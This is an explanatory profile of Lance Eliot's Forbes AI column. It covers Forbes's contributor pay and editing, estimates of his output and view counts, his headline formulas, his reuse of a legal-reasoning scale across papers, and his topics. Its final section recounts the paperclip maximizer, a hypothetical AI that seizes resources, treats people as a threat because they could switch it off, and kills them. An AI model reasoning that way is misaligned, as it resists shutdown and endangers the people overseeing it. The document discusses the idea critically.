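# Lance Eliot's Forbes column on artificial intelligence: output, format and style

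## Lance Eliot and the Forbes contributor system

Lance Eliot is a California-based artificial intelligence (AI) consultant who writes about the ethics, law and safety of AI for general readers on Forbes.com, the website of the American business magazine. He is a Forbes contributor, meaning he publishes on the site but is not on its staff. Forbes publishes many such writers under its own name through its contributor network, which opened in 2010, and has changed their terms several times since.

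This account relies on headline listings, Eliot's writing for other publishers, and what other people have written about him and about Forbes, rather than the text of his Forbes columns, because neither his author page nor a sample column would open. These sources provide enough evidence for dates, subjects and publishing rules, but little for how any single column reads.

Most of what is known about Eliot's career comes from the short, promotional biographies that publishers print beside his articles. The fullest, on the legal news site National Law Review, has a 2025 copyright and describes him as a "globally recognized AI scientist/consultant" who advises law firms through his company, Techbrium. It also lists earlier work as a technology executive, a venture capitalist, a partner in "a major consulting firm" and a professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an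 AI laboratory. It does not name the firm or the laboratory, or give dates for any of these jobs.

Eliot's title at Techbrium varies between sources. He signed *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) as the company's chief AI scientist. Thinkers360's *Lance Eliot*, a profile on a site where experts advertise for consulting and speaking work, lists him as founder and chief executive. The profile doesn't give the company's founding date or number of employees, so Techbrium could be a sizeable consultancy or one man's practice. Eliot was a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, by August 2020, and LawNext, a directory of legal technology, still listed him as one in March 2023. The National Law Review biography describes the fellowship as past.

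### From self-driving cars to law

Eliot's early columns were about self-driving cars. He wrote them for the trade site AI Trends under the label "AI Insider", which he also used for a podcast. The notes to his January 2018 episodes introduce him as "AI Insider and self-driving car industry guru". Each episode covers one topic as it applies to self-driving cars, such as motion sickness, driving in rain, edge computing (processing data in or near the car instead of in a distant data centre), or a Turing test for the car's AI. By July 2018 the range had widened to include burnout among developers and the theft of secrets. Eliot also turned the material into books, and a blurb at the bookseller ThriftBooks describes one on driverless cars as based on his "popular AI Insider series and podcasts".

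Eliot's Forbes column plausibly began in about 2019, but this is unconfirmed. The biography in his August 2020 paper credits him with "highly ranked AI books and columns", which is consistent with an early start but doesn't confirm it. *Dr Lance Eliot*, an undated profile in the British legal weekly New Law Journal, describes him as a current Forbes contributor and lists *AI and Legal Reasoning Essentials* as his latest book. The book came out in 2020, so the profile dates from that year or later. The column was well established by March 2023, when LawNext's biography of Eliot advertised total views in the millions.

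Eliot next began writing for law periodicals while continuing his Forbes column. Daily Journal's *Lance Eliot*, his author page at the legal newspaper, lists his first column there on 21 July 2020, a complaint about loose talk of "robo-lawyers". He then wrote for the paper almost weekly until November 2021, and once more in December 2022. The 2020 paper, from the first weeks of this run, sets out a seven-step scale, from 0 to 6, for how far AI can do legal reasoning without a human. A Daily Journal column on the same subject followed on 11 September. Global Legal Post's *Dr Lance Eliot* lists a February 2022 article on what lawyers need to know about AI.

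Apple lists Eliot's podcast *Self-Driving Cars* (2018) as active from 2018 to 2026. The episode notes from 2018 refer listeners to his own website on self-driving cars, while his notes from January and February 2026 refer them to the Forbes column. At some point between those dates, Forbes became the main place to find his work.

### How the contributor network works

Lewis DVorkin, then the chief product officer of Forbes, designed the contributor network and called it "incentive-based, entrepreneurial journalism". Poynter (2012), the journalism institute's publication, described how Forbes and its contributors divided the work two years after the network began. Contributors are independent contractors who come up with and write their own pieces, are responsible for their accuracy and build their own readership. Forbes supplies the publishing software and, at the time, paid some of them.

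Forbes favored subject experts over journalists. According to *The Forbes digital content model and power of the long-tail*, an undated account from the network's earlier years, about 85 per cent of contributors were "authors, academics, topic experts, business leaders and entrepreneurs", and the rest came from news outlets and trade publications. Eliot, a consultant and former professor, fits the larger group. Accounts differ on how hard it was to become a contributor. *The disarray and discontent at Forbes* (2023), a long report in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), says vetting was minimal at the start. Josh Steimle, a marketing executive who joined in 2013, told CJR for *Will efforts at reinvention improve contributor networks?* (2018) that his entire training was an editor saying he liked Steimle's personal blog and asking whether Steimle could publish it on Forbes.

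Forbes has tied contributors' pay to traffic from the beginning, though the formula has changed. At first it paid some contributors by the number of unique visitors their posts drew. About 60 per cent were unpaid just before February 2018, when Forbes announced that it would put every contributor on a paid contract. According to MediaPost's *Forbes Changes Contributor Network Status, Pays All Writers*, all 1,500 contributors would receive at least $250 a month, and those who posted more regularly would be guaranteed $500. Randall Lane, the chief content officer, also promised to "cut the bottom 10% annually". He compared the guarantee to a book advance. Earnings from traffic counted against it, contributors who earned less kept the full guarantee, and the count restarted each month.

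Under the older arrangement, more than 100 contributors earned five-figure sums in 2017, and five earned over $200,000. Roughly one in fifteen of the network's 1,500 contributors therefore made $10,000 or more that year.

The next change is the best documented, because Forbes editor Rob LaFranco explained it in an April 2020 email that TheWrap obtained and reported in *Forbes Ends $500 Guarantee for Contributors*. Forbes ended the $500 guarantee, which had required seven posts, and a small payment on stories more than 90 days old. It kept the $250 guarantee for anyone who wrote at least five posts a month, and it still paid half a cent for each one-time reader. At that rate, a contributor needed 50,000 one-time readers to match the guarantee. Forbes also cut the rate for repeat readers from five cents to one cent each and removed the cap of 100,000.

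LaFranco presented this as a chance to earn more, and for a very few writers it was. A contributor who reached the old cap made $5,000 from repeat readers. Under the new rate, that contributor made $1,000 from the same readership and needed 500,000 repeat readers to make $5,000 again.

CJR reported that by August 2023 Forbes had stopped paying contributors by unique visitors. The latest rule on record dates from December 2025, when Forbes ended the contracts of dozens of contributors. *Forbes cuts dozens of contributing writers* (Brooker, 2025) reports that editors told contributors that week to write at least two articles a month that "make an impact". Forbes dropped Jared Ranahan even though, he said, he had published ten stories a month for 17 months. He said he was given no reason. The site's traffic had fallen 59 per cent in the year to October 2025, and Forbes said in the email announcing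 the cuts that its contributor model had to be "financially sound". Coverage of the cuts gives no new pay rates, and no source reports what Forbes has paid Eliot. The general scale does not show his pay either, because contracts have differed by date and by writer.

How much Forbes edits contributors' articles before publication is less clear than how it pays them. Steimle published 164 articles in three years and remembered hearing from his editor about six times. A 2018 blog post, *Forbes will now pay all contributors. Will that improve “quality?”*, said that Forbes never edits these posts and acts only if somebody complains afterwards. The blogger's cousin, the economist Len Burman, had once posted an April Fool's satire as a contributor, which caused no trouble until it reached the top of Google News and fooled a lot of people. CJR's 2023 report describes a somewhat tighter system, with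 a semiannual review of contributors and a dedicated desk, set up by Lane, to review their work. Staff journalists thought the desk inadequate. "With the sheer number of articles that go up", the reporter Jemima McEvoy told CJR, "something is going to go wrong." It remains unclear whether the desk reads every article before publication, and there is no account of how Forbes's editors handle Eliot's articles.

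The headcount helps explain McEvoy's worry. In about 2014 the network had 1,200 contributors, while a critic quoted at the time by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, put the number of staff writers at about 45. In early 2018 there were 1,500 contributors, whom CJR described as "ongoing", and one count for 2019 gave "almost 3,000", a jump so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. In August 2023 Forbes had at least 2,000 contributors, hundreds of whom published every day, and around 200 people in its newsroom.

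### Criticism of the network and Forbes's defence

The best-known attack on the system is Joshua Benton's *An incomplete history of Forbes.com as a platform for scams* (2022), published by Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business. Benton's main argument, in the long extract that makes up Slashdot's *An Incomplete History of Forbes as a Platform for Scams*, is about incentives. Nearly all contributors write as a sideline and are paid according to how many articles they write and how many clicks they get, which Benton says encourages "low-grade clickbait, hot takes, and deceptive headlines". Many also write about the field they work in, because they know it best, and this creates conflicts of interest. Because nobody edited the articles unless they went viral, marketers could easily use the site to publish their messages under a famous name.

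The description of pay agrees with the 2020 email, in which contributors earn a guaranteed amount for a minimum number of posts and any further pay depends on readership. Benton's phrase "only occasionally paid" fits the network only before 2018. Actual cases support the concern about conflicts of interest. A public relations firm paid a contributor $600 in 2013 to publish a flattering story about Jeffrey Epstein, according to reporting by *The New York Times* that CJR cites. Heather Morgan wrote more than fifty articles for Forbes between 2017 and 2021, some of them on cryptocurrency, before police arrested her and her husband on charges of conspiring to launder stolen cryptocurrency. These cases involve a handful of people out of thousands, so they show that the checks could fail badly but not how often an ordinary contributor's article misleads readers.

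Forbes has defended the model since its early days on fairly consistent grounds, including contributors' expertise. Talking Biz News quotes a company statement that borrows a line from Dan Bigman, then a managing editor: "If you're good enough to quote, you should be good enough to write." The statement also cites Joy's Law, the computer scientist Bill Joy's remark that most of the smartest people work for someone else, to argue that a publisher should give them a platform rather than try to hire them. In Digiday's *Why Forbes sees a platform approach building its brand, not diluting it*, from about 2014, chief executive Mike Perlis defended the model's quality, calling the company "very discerning, very picky" about whom it admitted. That claim is hard to reconcile with Steimle's recruitment a year or so earlier.

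Lane's argument in 2018 was mainly economic. He said contributors had let Forbes cover far more subjects while expanding its full-time newsroom, and had freed staff reporters for "deep-dive journalism". He added that the existing pay rates, which the new contracts left unchanged, rewarded a loyal audience over "quick eyeballs". The blogger of 2018 answered that a loyal audience is just eyeballs added up over time, and has nothing to do with whether an article is true. That seems right about accuracy, though returning readers have at least found something worth returning for. Forbes still defended the network during the cuts of December 2025, when a spokesperson called it "vital to Forbes' future" and said that more than 200 new contributors had joined that year.

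Eliot is close to the kind of writer that defenders of the contributor system have in mind, a specialist writing about his own field. This also raises the conflict-of-interest worry, because he sells advice about AI to law firms and writes about AI and law. Finding out whether any column has touched a client's business would require the columns and a client list.

Lane told CJR in 2018 that the site labels contributors clearly and that readers know the difference between contributors and staff. But conference hosts kept introducing Steimle as a Forbes writer, even though Forbes was strict that he call himself a contributor. Eliot's biographies vary in how they describe his role. New Law Journal calls him a Forbes contributor, National Law Review refers to "his popular column in Forbes", and Thinkers360 lists him as a "Forbes columnist".

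## Output and readership in the available records

No dated total from Eliot or a publisher has turned up to support loose claims that he has written "thousands" of Forbes columns, so any figure is an estimate. The best starting point is his Thinkers360 profile, which lists 25 Forbes columns by date.

The earliest of the 25 columns came out on 24 March 2022 and the latest on 15 June, 83 days later, an average of one every three and a half days. From 11 April to 19 May, Eliot published every Monday and Thursday, twelve columns in all. He left more than four days between columns only once, at the end of May.

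Every entry on the profile is labelled "Import from forbes.com", and none is later than June 2022, although the column continued. Most likely somebody imported Eliot's 25 latest columns in one batch and never updated the profile. If so, nobody selected which columns to include, and the list fairly represents his pace that spring, though not in other years.

At the 2022 pace of one column every three and a half days, Eliot would write about 105 a year. The column plausibly began in 2019, and it was still running on 3 February 2026, when he wrote about AI companies making money from users' mental health conversations. HMP Global, a health-care events company, summarised that piece in *Policymakers And Lawmakers Eyeing New Regulations To Restrict Monetization* (2026). The 2022 pace would give about 840 columns over the eight years from the start of 2019 to the end of 2026. If the gap in late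 May is due to one missing entry, the pace rises to 110 a year and the total to 880.

Even 2,000 columns, the lowest number that could count as "thousands", would have required an average of 250 a year, or nearly five a week. If the 2022 pace was typical of the early years, Eliot would have had about 420 columns by the end of 2022 and would have needed almost 400 a year from then on, or more than one a day.

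That isn't impossible, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave anyone writing about AI far more to cover. But Eliot's pace in spring 2022, about nine columns a month, was already high for the network. Forbes had required five a month for its monthly guarantee in 2020, and Jared Ranahan, a contributor Forbes dropped in 2025, published ten a month. The best estimate for Forbes alone is in the high hundreds, though a few faster years could have taken the total past a thousand.

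### Law columns, podcasts and other work

The claim of "thousands" would be easier to justify if it covered everything Eliot publishes. The fullest record outside Forbes is Daily Journal's list of his columns, which has 71 entries, though the page prints the whole list twice. Seventy of them belong to a weekly run that lasted 16 months across 2020 and 2021. These columns were never more than nine days apart, except for a 16-day break in August 2021.

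Eliot's Daily Journal columns ended four months before the Thinkers360 list begins, so his output there and at Forbes can't be compared over the same period. If he was already writing for Forbes twice a week in 2020 and 2021, he was producing about three columns a week in all. The Daily Journal would still add only 71 columns to his total. Those columns probably had far fewer readers, since the newspaper charges $95 a month for a subscription or $45 for seven days' access to a single article. Eliot also wrote one article for Global Legal Post, in February 2022.

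He also has two podcasts, each with about 100 episodes. Play Podcasts, a podcast directory, lists 101 episodes of Eliot's *AI & Law*, the latest from 2 May 2026. The most recent fifty, which go back to March 2022, average about six minutes. Eliot's pace has slowed from four episodes in October 2021 alone to 11 in all of 2023 and eight in 2024. After a six-month break, he resumed in May 2025 and has since released about one a month.

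Apple gives a total of exactly 100 episodes for Eliot's older series, *Self-Driving Cars*, but that may be the most it lists, in which case the real total is higher. This podcast is also monthly and ran until at least 2 August 2026, when the episode covered how self-driving cars handle acceleration. New episodes of both this series and *AI & Law* came out on 2 July, 2 August and 3 September 2025. The two series shared release dates again in April and May 2026, so Eliot probably uploads them together. The self-driving episodes are longer, with two from 2025 lasting 16 and 18 minutes.

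The *AI & Law* notes also help to date Eliot's shift towards Forbes as the main place to find his work. He referred listeners to his own website on AI and law until July 2024, and to his Forbes column from 31 August 2024.

Some podcast episodes repeat material from columns or other episodes. All four episodes from October 2021 came out within two days of a Daily Journal column on the same subject, and four of the eight *AI & Law* episodes from 2025 have almost the same titles as episodes from 2023 or early 2024. Adding the podcasts to the columns therefore counts some material twice.

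Eliot's Substack newsletter, *AI For Mental Health* (2025), is much smaller. He published its 12 posts on four days in 2025: three on 3 February, four on 9 March, three on 12 April and two on 8 June. These dates are a poor guide to how quickly he writes, since a batch may contain weeks of work or pieces he had already written for somewhere else.

The bookseller AbeBooks lists 71 book titles under Eliot's name, by coincidence the same number as his Daily Journal columns. The list may include more than one edition of the same book, and some of the books draw on his earlier columns and podcasts.

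If each book, newsletter post and six-minute recording counts as one piece, these, the law articles and the estimated 840 Forbes columns total about 1,200. This total excludes the "AI Insider" columns for AI Trends and Eliot's research papers because no count of either is available. One such paper, *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* (2020), applies his seven-step scale for AI legal reasoning to the policing of anti-competitive behaviour. The excluded works would have to number about 800 to bring the total to 2,000. A long run of AI Trends columns might supply a good part of that, but the total would then describe Eliot's whole career, not his Forbes column.

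### View counts

Eliot's biographies don't give the number of columns he has written, but several give a number of views. The most common figure is 6.8 million, which LawNext gives for his Forbes column and Daily Journal gives for "his AI columns", a phrase that would also cover his work for AI Trends and for Daily Journal itself. AbeBooks lists 7.4 million for the Forbes column "and other writings", while National Law Review lists 8.1 million for the Forbes column alone. Each biography puts a plus sign after its number.

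None of them gives a source. The most likely one is Eliot himself, with the publishers reprinting what he sent them. He may well have had real data, since Forbes paid contributors by traffic for years and must have measured it. But nobody has published an independent count to compare with his.

A bigger problem is that Daily Journal displays the same 6.8 million figure beside three of Eliot's columns from different dates: *Artificial intelligence aiming to shape the next era of the law* (2 October 2020), *A quick and handy primer on AI and the law* (8 July 2021) and *Prudently getting up-to-speed about AI and the law* (20 October 2021). If the figure was correct on all three dates, his columns gained almost no views in a year when he was publishing at least weekly.

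More likely, the newspaper's website keeps one biography for each author and shows the current version beside every column, however old. The figure would then date from the biography's last edit. The author's note in Eliot's December 2020 antitrust paper is consistent with this, because it mentions his columns but gives no view total. This is weak evidence, since a writer might leave such a number out of a research paper anyway.

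LawNext's page is dated 10 March 2023, which makes it the best source for dating the 6.8 million figure. The AbeBooks biography is undated, but it mentions generative AI and large language models, so it was probably written in late 2022 or later. National Law Review's page has a 2025 copyright line, which may be newer than the biography above it. The order of the three totals is plausible, but the time between them is uncertain.

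At his 2022 pace, Eliot would have published about 440 Forbes columns by March 2023, so 6.8 million views would average about 15,000 per column. If the total reached 8.1 million by early 2025, he gained 1.3 million views in two years, during which the same pace would have produced 210 more columns. Even if all the new views went to those columns, they would average only about 6,000 each.

Readership per column may have fallen that far, but it is just as possible that one of the totals was out of date when the publisher printed it, or that Eliot's pace changed. A faster pace would lower the later average further, to little more than 1,600 views per column at the 400 columns a year needed to reach "thousands". Views could also be spread very unevenly, with a few popular columns drawing most of the traffic, which none of these averages would show.

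A view normally means that somebody opened a page, and the same person can do that many times, so even an accurate total would not show how many people read the column. A total of 6.8 million could come from 6.8 million people who each opened one column, or from 68,000 who each opened a hundred. Forbes's 2020 pay rules separated one-time readers from repeat readers, but the totals in Eliot's biographies do not. It is also unclear from the biographies whether the totals include people who left after the headline or automated programs that loaded the page.

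Influence is even harder to measure. Thinkers360 gives Eliot 121 "influencer" points, calculated with a "patent-pending algorithm", and lists his position as a Forbes columnist as an "influencer award". Neither is evidence that anyone changed their mind or acted on something he wrote. HMP Global's summary of the February 2026 column is better evidence, though only one case, because someone there thought the argument worth passing on to a health care audience.

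## Headlines, recurring examples and self-citation

Eliot's Thinkers360 profile gives the full headline and a short summary of each of its 25 Forbes columns, which show how he presented the column in spring 2022. The headlines follow a formula. All 25 mention self-driving cars after the last comma, and 21 end with the words "Self-Driving Cars". Twenty-four contain the phrase "AI Ethics" (the study of how people should build and use AI), and 18 begin with it. The headlines range from 14 to 29 words.

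### The parts of a headline

The headline of 5 May is typical. It begins "AI Ethics Is Especially Vexed By That AI Confinement Problem" and ends "Including The Knotty Particulars For Confining Autonomous Self-Driving Cars". The confinement problem is how to stop an AI system from acting beyond the limits people set for it. "Vexed" adds emotion, and "that" implies the reader has already heard of the problem. A reader new to the subject learns only that the problem exists, causes concern and has some connection with self-driving cars.

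In 14 of the 25 headlines, Eliot writes about AI ethics as if it were a person. In six, it is flustered, alarmed, fretting, "tempted but hesitant" or, in two of them, vexed. In the other eight, it acts, for example by battling a myth, wrestling with accidents or welcoming a risk framework. In one April headline he does the same with the cars, writing that the uncanny valley (the unease people feel at machines that seem almost human) "rattles" them.

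When a headline describes a field of study as vexed, the reader cannot tell who is worried. Only one headline attributes the alarm to people, unnamed "experts" worried about AI with both good and harmful uses. The summaries are equally vague, with phrases such as "some predict", "worries are" and "a bubbling up theory". Only two of the 25 entries mention a document that a reader could look up: the UNESCO agreement on AI ethics and a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. The columns themselves may name many more sources, but from the headline and summary alone, a reader usually cannot distinguish a documented dispute from a worry of Eliot's own.

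The formula became stricter over the spring. Up to 12 May, only four of 15 headlines introduced the cars with "Including", and the others used phrases such as "Which Looms Over" or "Useful Even For". From 16 May, all ten headlines used "Including".

Thinkers360 tags 24 of the columns "AI Ethics". The one exception has "Ethical AI" in its headline instead, so the site probably assigns tags by matching words. Search engines may also have matched the exact phrase, which would have helped a contributor whose pay depended on traffic, but there is no evidence that Eliot used it for this reason.

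His Daily Journal headlines are shorter, at 14 words or fewer, and none of the 71 mentions self-driving cars. Editing may explain part of the difference in length. In a research paper, Eliot cites one of these columns as "Amping Antitrust Vigilance Via AI", but the newspaper's list has "via artificial intelligence", so someone there probably changed it. The Forbes headline of 28 April 2022, as Thinkers360 reproduces it, refers to "the Inevitably Of AI Accidents", a slip for "inevitability" that an editor would normally catch. One slip is weak evidence, but it fits what other contributors have said about light editing at Forbes.

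### The self-driving car as stock example

Eliot had been applying general topics to self-driving cars since his "AI Insider" days, and he was still doing it on his podcast in 2022. The podcast directory Chartable lists an episode on "motivational AI and self-driving cars" from 17 June, two days after the last Forbes column on the Thinkers360 list, and one on "open source and self-driving cars" from July. Eliot also paired "AI rights" with self-driving cars. Such pairings are natural in a podcast about self-driving cars, but Eliot chose to make them in a column about AI in general too.

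No original AI Trends column is available to compare with the Forbes columns, but Eliot's *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (2020) cites three from 2018, titled "Turing Test for AI", "Common Sense Reasoning and AI" and "Singularity and AI". None of these titles mentions cars. Eliot may have shortened them for the paper, since the Turing test column appeared in January 2018 and his podcast for that month covered a Turing test for a self-driving car's AI.

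The same reference list includes five Forbes columns, the oldest from 8 December 2019, which confirms that Eliot was writing for Forbes before 2020. The headlines include "Artificial Stupidity Could be the Crux to AI" and "Strong AI Versus Weak AI Is Completely Misunderstood", and none of the five headlines mentions self-driving cars or AI ethics. Eliot picked these columns for a paper about AI and legal reasoning, so they are not a fair sample of his early columns, but they suggest that he didn't always use the 2022 formula.

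There is even less evidence for later years. It is unknown whether the February 2026 column on mental health conversations mentioned cars.

Using self-driving cars as the recurring example helps general readers. Most people know what a car does and what happens when a driver makes a mistake, so they can picture an otherwise abstract problem. Proxy discrimination, in which an AI system disadvantages a group by relying on a stand-in such as a postcode, is easier to understand when the example is driverless taxis that rarely visit a poor district. Regular readers can also compare different problems in the same machine. The example also let Eliot write about a technology he had covered for years.

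The example suits columns on AI accidents, the myth that AI is infallible, and adversarial attacks, in which somebody designs an input, such as a doctored road sign, to fool a system. It adds much less to a column on ethics-washing, where companies falsely claim to follow ethical principles, because the deception is much the same whatever the company sells. The link also looks speculative in places, as three of the headlines introduce the cars with "possibly".

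The car examples also take space from other cases. Many disputes in AI ethics concern hiring, lending or policing, where the harm is an unfair decision that the person affected may never discover. A car crash is a poor model for that kind of harm. A real case from one of those fields would teach a reader more than a hypothetical car, though Eliot may have included such cases in the columns too.

Eliot could change the example to suit his readers. In July 2021 he told lawyers reading the Daily Journal that neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules, "aims to boost the law profession". Ten months later he wrote about the same technology for Forbes, under a headline that ended with a mention of self-driving cars.

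### One scale in ten papers

Eliot's research papers show his reuse of material more directly, because readers can compare their wording. Between August and December 2020 he posted at least eleven preprints, papers that an author puts online without waiting for a journal. One of the first set out his seven-step scale for AI legal reasoning, which he adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At least nine of the others present the scale again.

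Five of them introduce it in the same sentences, with only the reference number changed: *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice* (2020), *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (2020), *AI and Legal Argumentation* (2020) and *The Next Era of American Law Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI* (2020).

The match is even closer between Eliot's *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020), on forecasting court decisions, and his *Legal Sentiment Analysis and Opinion Mining (LSAOM)* (2020), on detecting feelings and opinions in legal language. Apart from reference numbers, the two papers describe all seven levels in identical words, and both omit the same full stop.

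After the summary, Eliot fits the scale to the paper's subject, sometimes by changing a single word. For predicting judgments, the top three levels are "Domain Predictive", "Holistic Predictive" and "Pansophic Predictive". In the sentiment paper "Predictive" becomes "Perceptive", and in *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* it becomes "Incisive". The antitrust paper still refers to a "more fluent and capable perceptive means" at the higher levels, so Eliot almost certainly made that passage by editing the sentiment paper. He also seems to have reused a title page, since at least five of the papers misspell his company as "Techbruim" under his name.

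Ten of the papers have a Daily Journal column on the same subject:

| Paper | Posted in 2020 | Daily Journal column | Published in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice* | August | Bolstering principles of justice with online lawyering, AI | 28 August |
| *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* | August | Will artificial intelligence spawn a 'Legal Singularity'? | 2 September |
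| *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework* | August | Autonomous levels of artificial intelligence as applied to the law | 11 September |
| *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* | September | Legal micro-directives and AI: the future of the law? | 17 September |
| *AI and Legal Argumentation* | September | Legal argumentation and artificial intelligence | 25 September |
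| *The Next Era of American Law Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI* | September | Artificial intelligence aiming to shape the next era of the law | 2 October |
| *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP)* | September | Legal judgment predictions are being boosted by artificial intelligence | 8 October |
| *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* | August | Importance of the Turing Test for AI and the law | 12 November |
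| *Legal Sentiment Analysis and Opinion Mining (LSAOM)* | October | Legal sentiment analysis, opinion mining and AI | 18 November |
| *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* | December | Amping antitrust vigilance via artificial intelligence | 29 December |

The first seven pairs cover every column Eliot published in the newspaper from 28 August to 8 October. His 30 October column, on putting both law and morality into AI, may belong to an eleventh pair, since it matches a paper he gave at a Harvard conference that July. Eliot's *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law* (2020) has no obvious match. The headlines show only that each pair shares a subject, and Eliot may have written each column from scratch.

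Each paper adds its own new material around a large block of old text. In the one on judgment prediction, Eliot divides a legal case into seven stages, from before it starts to the end of the last appeal, and points out that at any stage, someone could make a prediction about any later one. In the sentiment paper, he argues that feelings and opinions need separate analysis, and illustrates this with a lawyer's famous 1870 courtroom tribute to a dead dog. In the antitrust paper, he proposes a six-phase cycle of detecting, punishing and monitoring anti-competitive behaviour.

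### Self-citation in the papers

Eliot is by far the most cited author in his own papers. His works make up 13 of the 57 references in the paper on the Turing test, 12 of 92 in the one on judgment prediction, 13 of 85 in the one on sentiment and 14 of 89 in the one on antitrust. That is 52 of 323 in total, or about one in six. Nobody else appears more than four times in any of these lists, and the one person who appears four times does so partly because Eliot lists the same publication twice.

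Some of this self-citation was unavoidable, because Eliot had only just proposed the scale and there was little or no outside work on it to cite. The other five-sixths of the papers' references are to other people's work, and he quotes many of them at length.

The citations for the scale itself are harder to defend. The five papers with the shared introduction cite a single earlier work for details of the scale. The judgment prediction paper cites six works, all by Eliot, and the sentiment paper cites nine. One of the nine is the August paper that proposed the scale, and at least seven of the other eight take the scale from that paper.

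Eliot also cites his journalism to support his research. Eight of his 13 self-citations in the Turing test paper are to his Forbes and AI Trends columns. For the scale of legal reasoning, he cites the August paper, his Forbes column on artificial stupidity and his AI Trends column on the Turing test, though neither column's title suggests such a scale. The reference numbers may have shifted during editing.

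In the antitrust paper, Eliot cites six references for the statement that people worry the antitrust community has been slow to consider AI. One is his own Daily Journal column on the subject, published the same month, so he is counting himself among the people whose concern he reports.

These figures show that Eliot habitually refers to his own work in his research writing, but they don't measure how often he does so in Forbes.

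### Podcast notes that lead to Forbes

Eliot's self-driving podcast began promoting the Forbes column on the same day *AI & Law* did. A month earlier, according to Chartable, he was still sending the self-driving podcast's listeners to his own website. All five of its episodes from April to August 2026 include the Forbes link.

The link in Eliot's notes goes to his Forbes author page, which covers everything he writes there, rather than to a column about the episode's subject. Listeners who want the promised "further info" have to search for it, so the notes advertise the column more than they document the episode.

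He repeats subjects here too. The August 2024 and April 2026 episodes were both about zipper merging, in which drivers from two lanes take turns to join one. In May 2019, one listener reviewing Eliot's podcast on Apple liked the content but complained that he read "word for word from a script or paper".

### The case for and against repetition

Repetition helps readers who see only one piece. Someone who finds a Forbes column through a search engine needs the background explained there, and a lawyer who reads Daily Journal is unlikely to have read a preprint first. Condensing a long paper into a short newspaper column is useful, and the full summary of the scale lets people read about antitrust without first finding the August paper.

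Still, one paragraph and a reference to the August paper would have been enough for a piece to stand alone for most readers. Eliot even repeats himself within papers. He presents the scale in one chart by rows and in another by columns, and explains that the second "does not introduce any new facets". In the Turing test paper, he goes through his recommendations level by level, lists them again element by element, and then puts them in two more charts.

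Because of this repetition, regular readers get less new material in each piece than its length suggests. It can also make an idea look better established than it is. A researcher who came across the scale in ten papers within five months might take it for an accepted standard, although Eliot wrote all ten.

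## Explaining AI ethics, law and safety to general readers

Eliot's Forbes columns from spring 2022 gave readers a broad introduction to the arguments about AI. Judging by the headlines and summaries on Thinkers360, eleven of the 25 columns are about ethics and AI's place in society, eight are about safety, five are about law and governance, and one is about a technique, neuro-symbolic AI. These categories overlap, so the column on auditing AI systems for ethical compliance, for example, could count as ethics or governance.

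The ethics columns cover proxy discrimination, ethics-washing, AI for children, the power relations that biased systems may hide, and whether AI could goad people into behaving badly. On safety, Eliot wrote about accidents, confinement, insiders who tamper with a system's training, and dual use, where the same AI can serve both good and harmful purposes. Three of the safety columns are about using AI against AI. In March he considered ethical AI that monitors unethical AI, in May adversarial attacks on harmful systems, and in June deliberately training toxic AI to help find other toxic AI. A newspaper reader would seldom have come across these ideas in 2022. The obvious difficulty is who checks the monitoring AI, and the March summary only calls the approach "tricky".

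One of the law and governance columns is about whether people have a right to know what AI systems infer about them. April columns cover the UNESCO agreement and the NIST risk framework, which are both soft law, meaning guidance that carries no legal penalty.

The 9 May column is about a much harsher measure, AI disgorgement, in which an authority orders a company to destroy an AI system. The summary correctly says that "governmental authorities" do this. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered it several times since 2019, starting with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the headline misleadingly presents it as a remedy for "AI wrongdoing", possibly even for "misbehaving" self-driving cars. The FTC has used it against companies that built their systems with improperly obtained data, so a car that drives badly would not qualify unless its maker had also misused data.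 Still, Eliot chose a lasting subject. Four years later Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a recorded discussion between two legal academics, were still debating the remedy and what might lie beyond it.

Most of Eliot's Daily Journal columns are about what AI can do for legal work, and perhaps ten are about laws that govern AI. He presents the harms of AI differently when he writes for lawyers. In *Adapting our laws to rein in AI before things get woefully out of hand* (2021), Eliot describes discriminatory systems and a movement to revise the law. Two months earlier, in *Bad artificial intelligence will be a lawyering goldmine* (2021), he had treated much the same problem as a source of work for specialists.

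The summaries can also blur legal distinctions. The summary for Eliot (2021), in *When AI is the criminal*, begins with people using AI to commit crimes, then turns to whether the law can cope "when the AI is the crook". Unlike the first situation, the second may involve no human offender to prosecute.

### The paperclip maximizer

Eliot has also written about the paperclip maximizer, one of the best-known thought experiments in AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2003. In it, people give a highly intelligent machine the sole goal of making paperclips, and the machine pursues that goal at any cost. Eliot (2021), in *Fabled paperclip maximizer saga elicits AI and law lessons*, introduced the idea to readers of the Daily Journal. He opens by joking that most attorneys "probably don't give much thought to paper clips" and then credits Bostrom's paper. According to the summary,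 critics find parts of the story farfetched, but it still holds useful insights for the law. The newspaper's free preview ends before describing those insights.

Eliot had given his own view of the paperclip story a year earlier, in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*. In his telling, the AI uses up all of the earth's production capacity, and in the bleakest version it decides that people are preventing it from making more paperclips and kills them. He then takes up an objection from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who asks why a superintelligent machine would be so "dimwitted" as to behave like this. Eliot concludes that readers should treat such doomsday stories with caution.

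But the machine in Bostrom's story isn't stupid. It may understand that nobody wanted a planet of paperclips, but its goal gives it no reason to care. *AI and the Law* (2023), a chapter in a book on technology ethics, makes this clearer in its abstract by giving the machine's reasons. The machine learns to handle money, buy metal and build factories because these help it make paperclips. It sees people as a threat because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Someone could argue that a truly intelligent machine would question its goal, but Eliot doesn't. He treats the danger as a failure of intelligence, which would leave a lay reader with the wrong idea of why some researchers worry.

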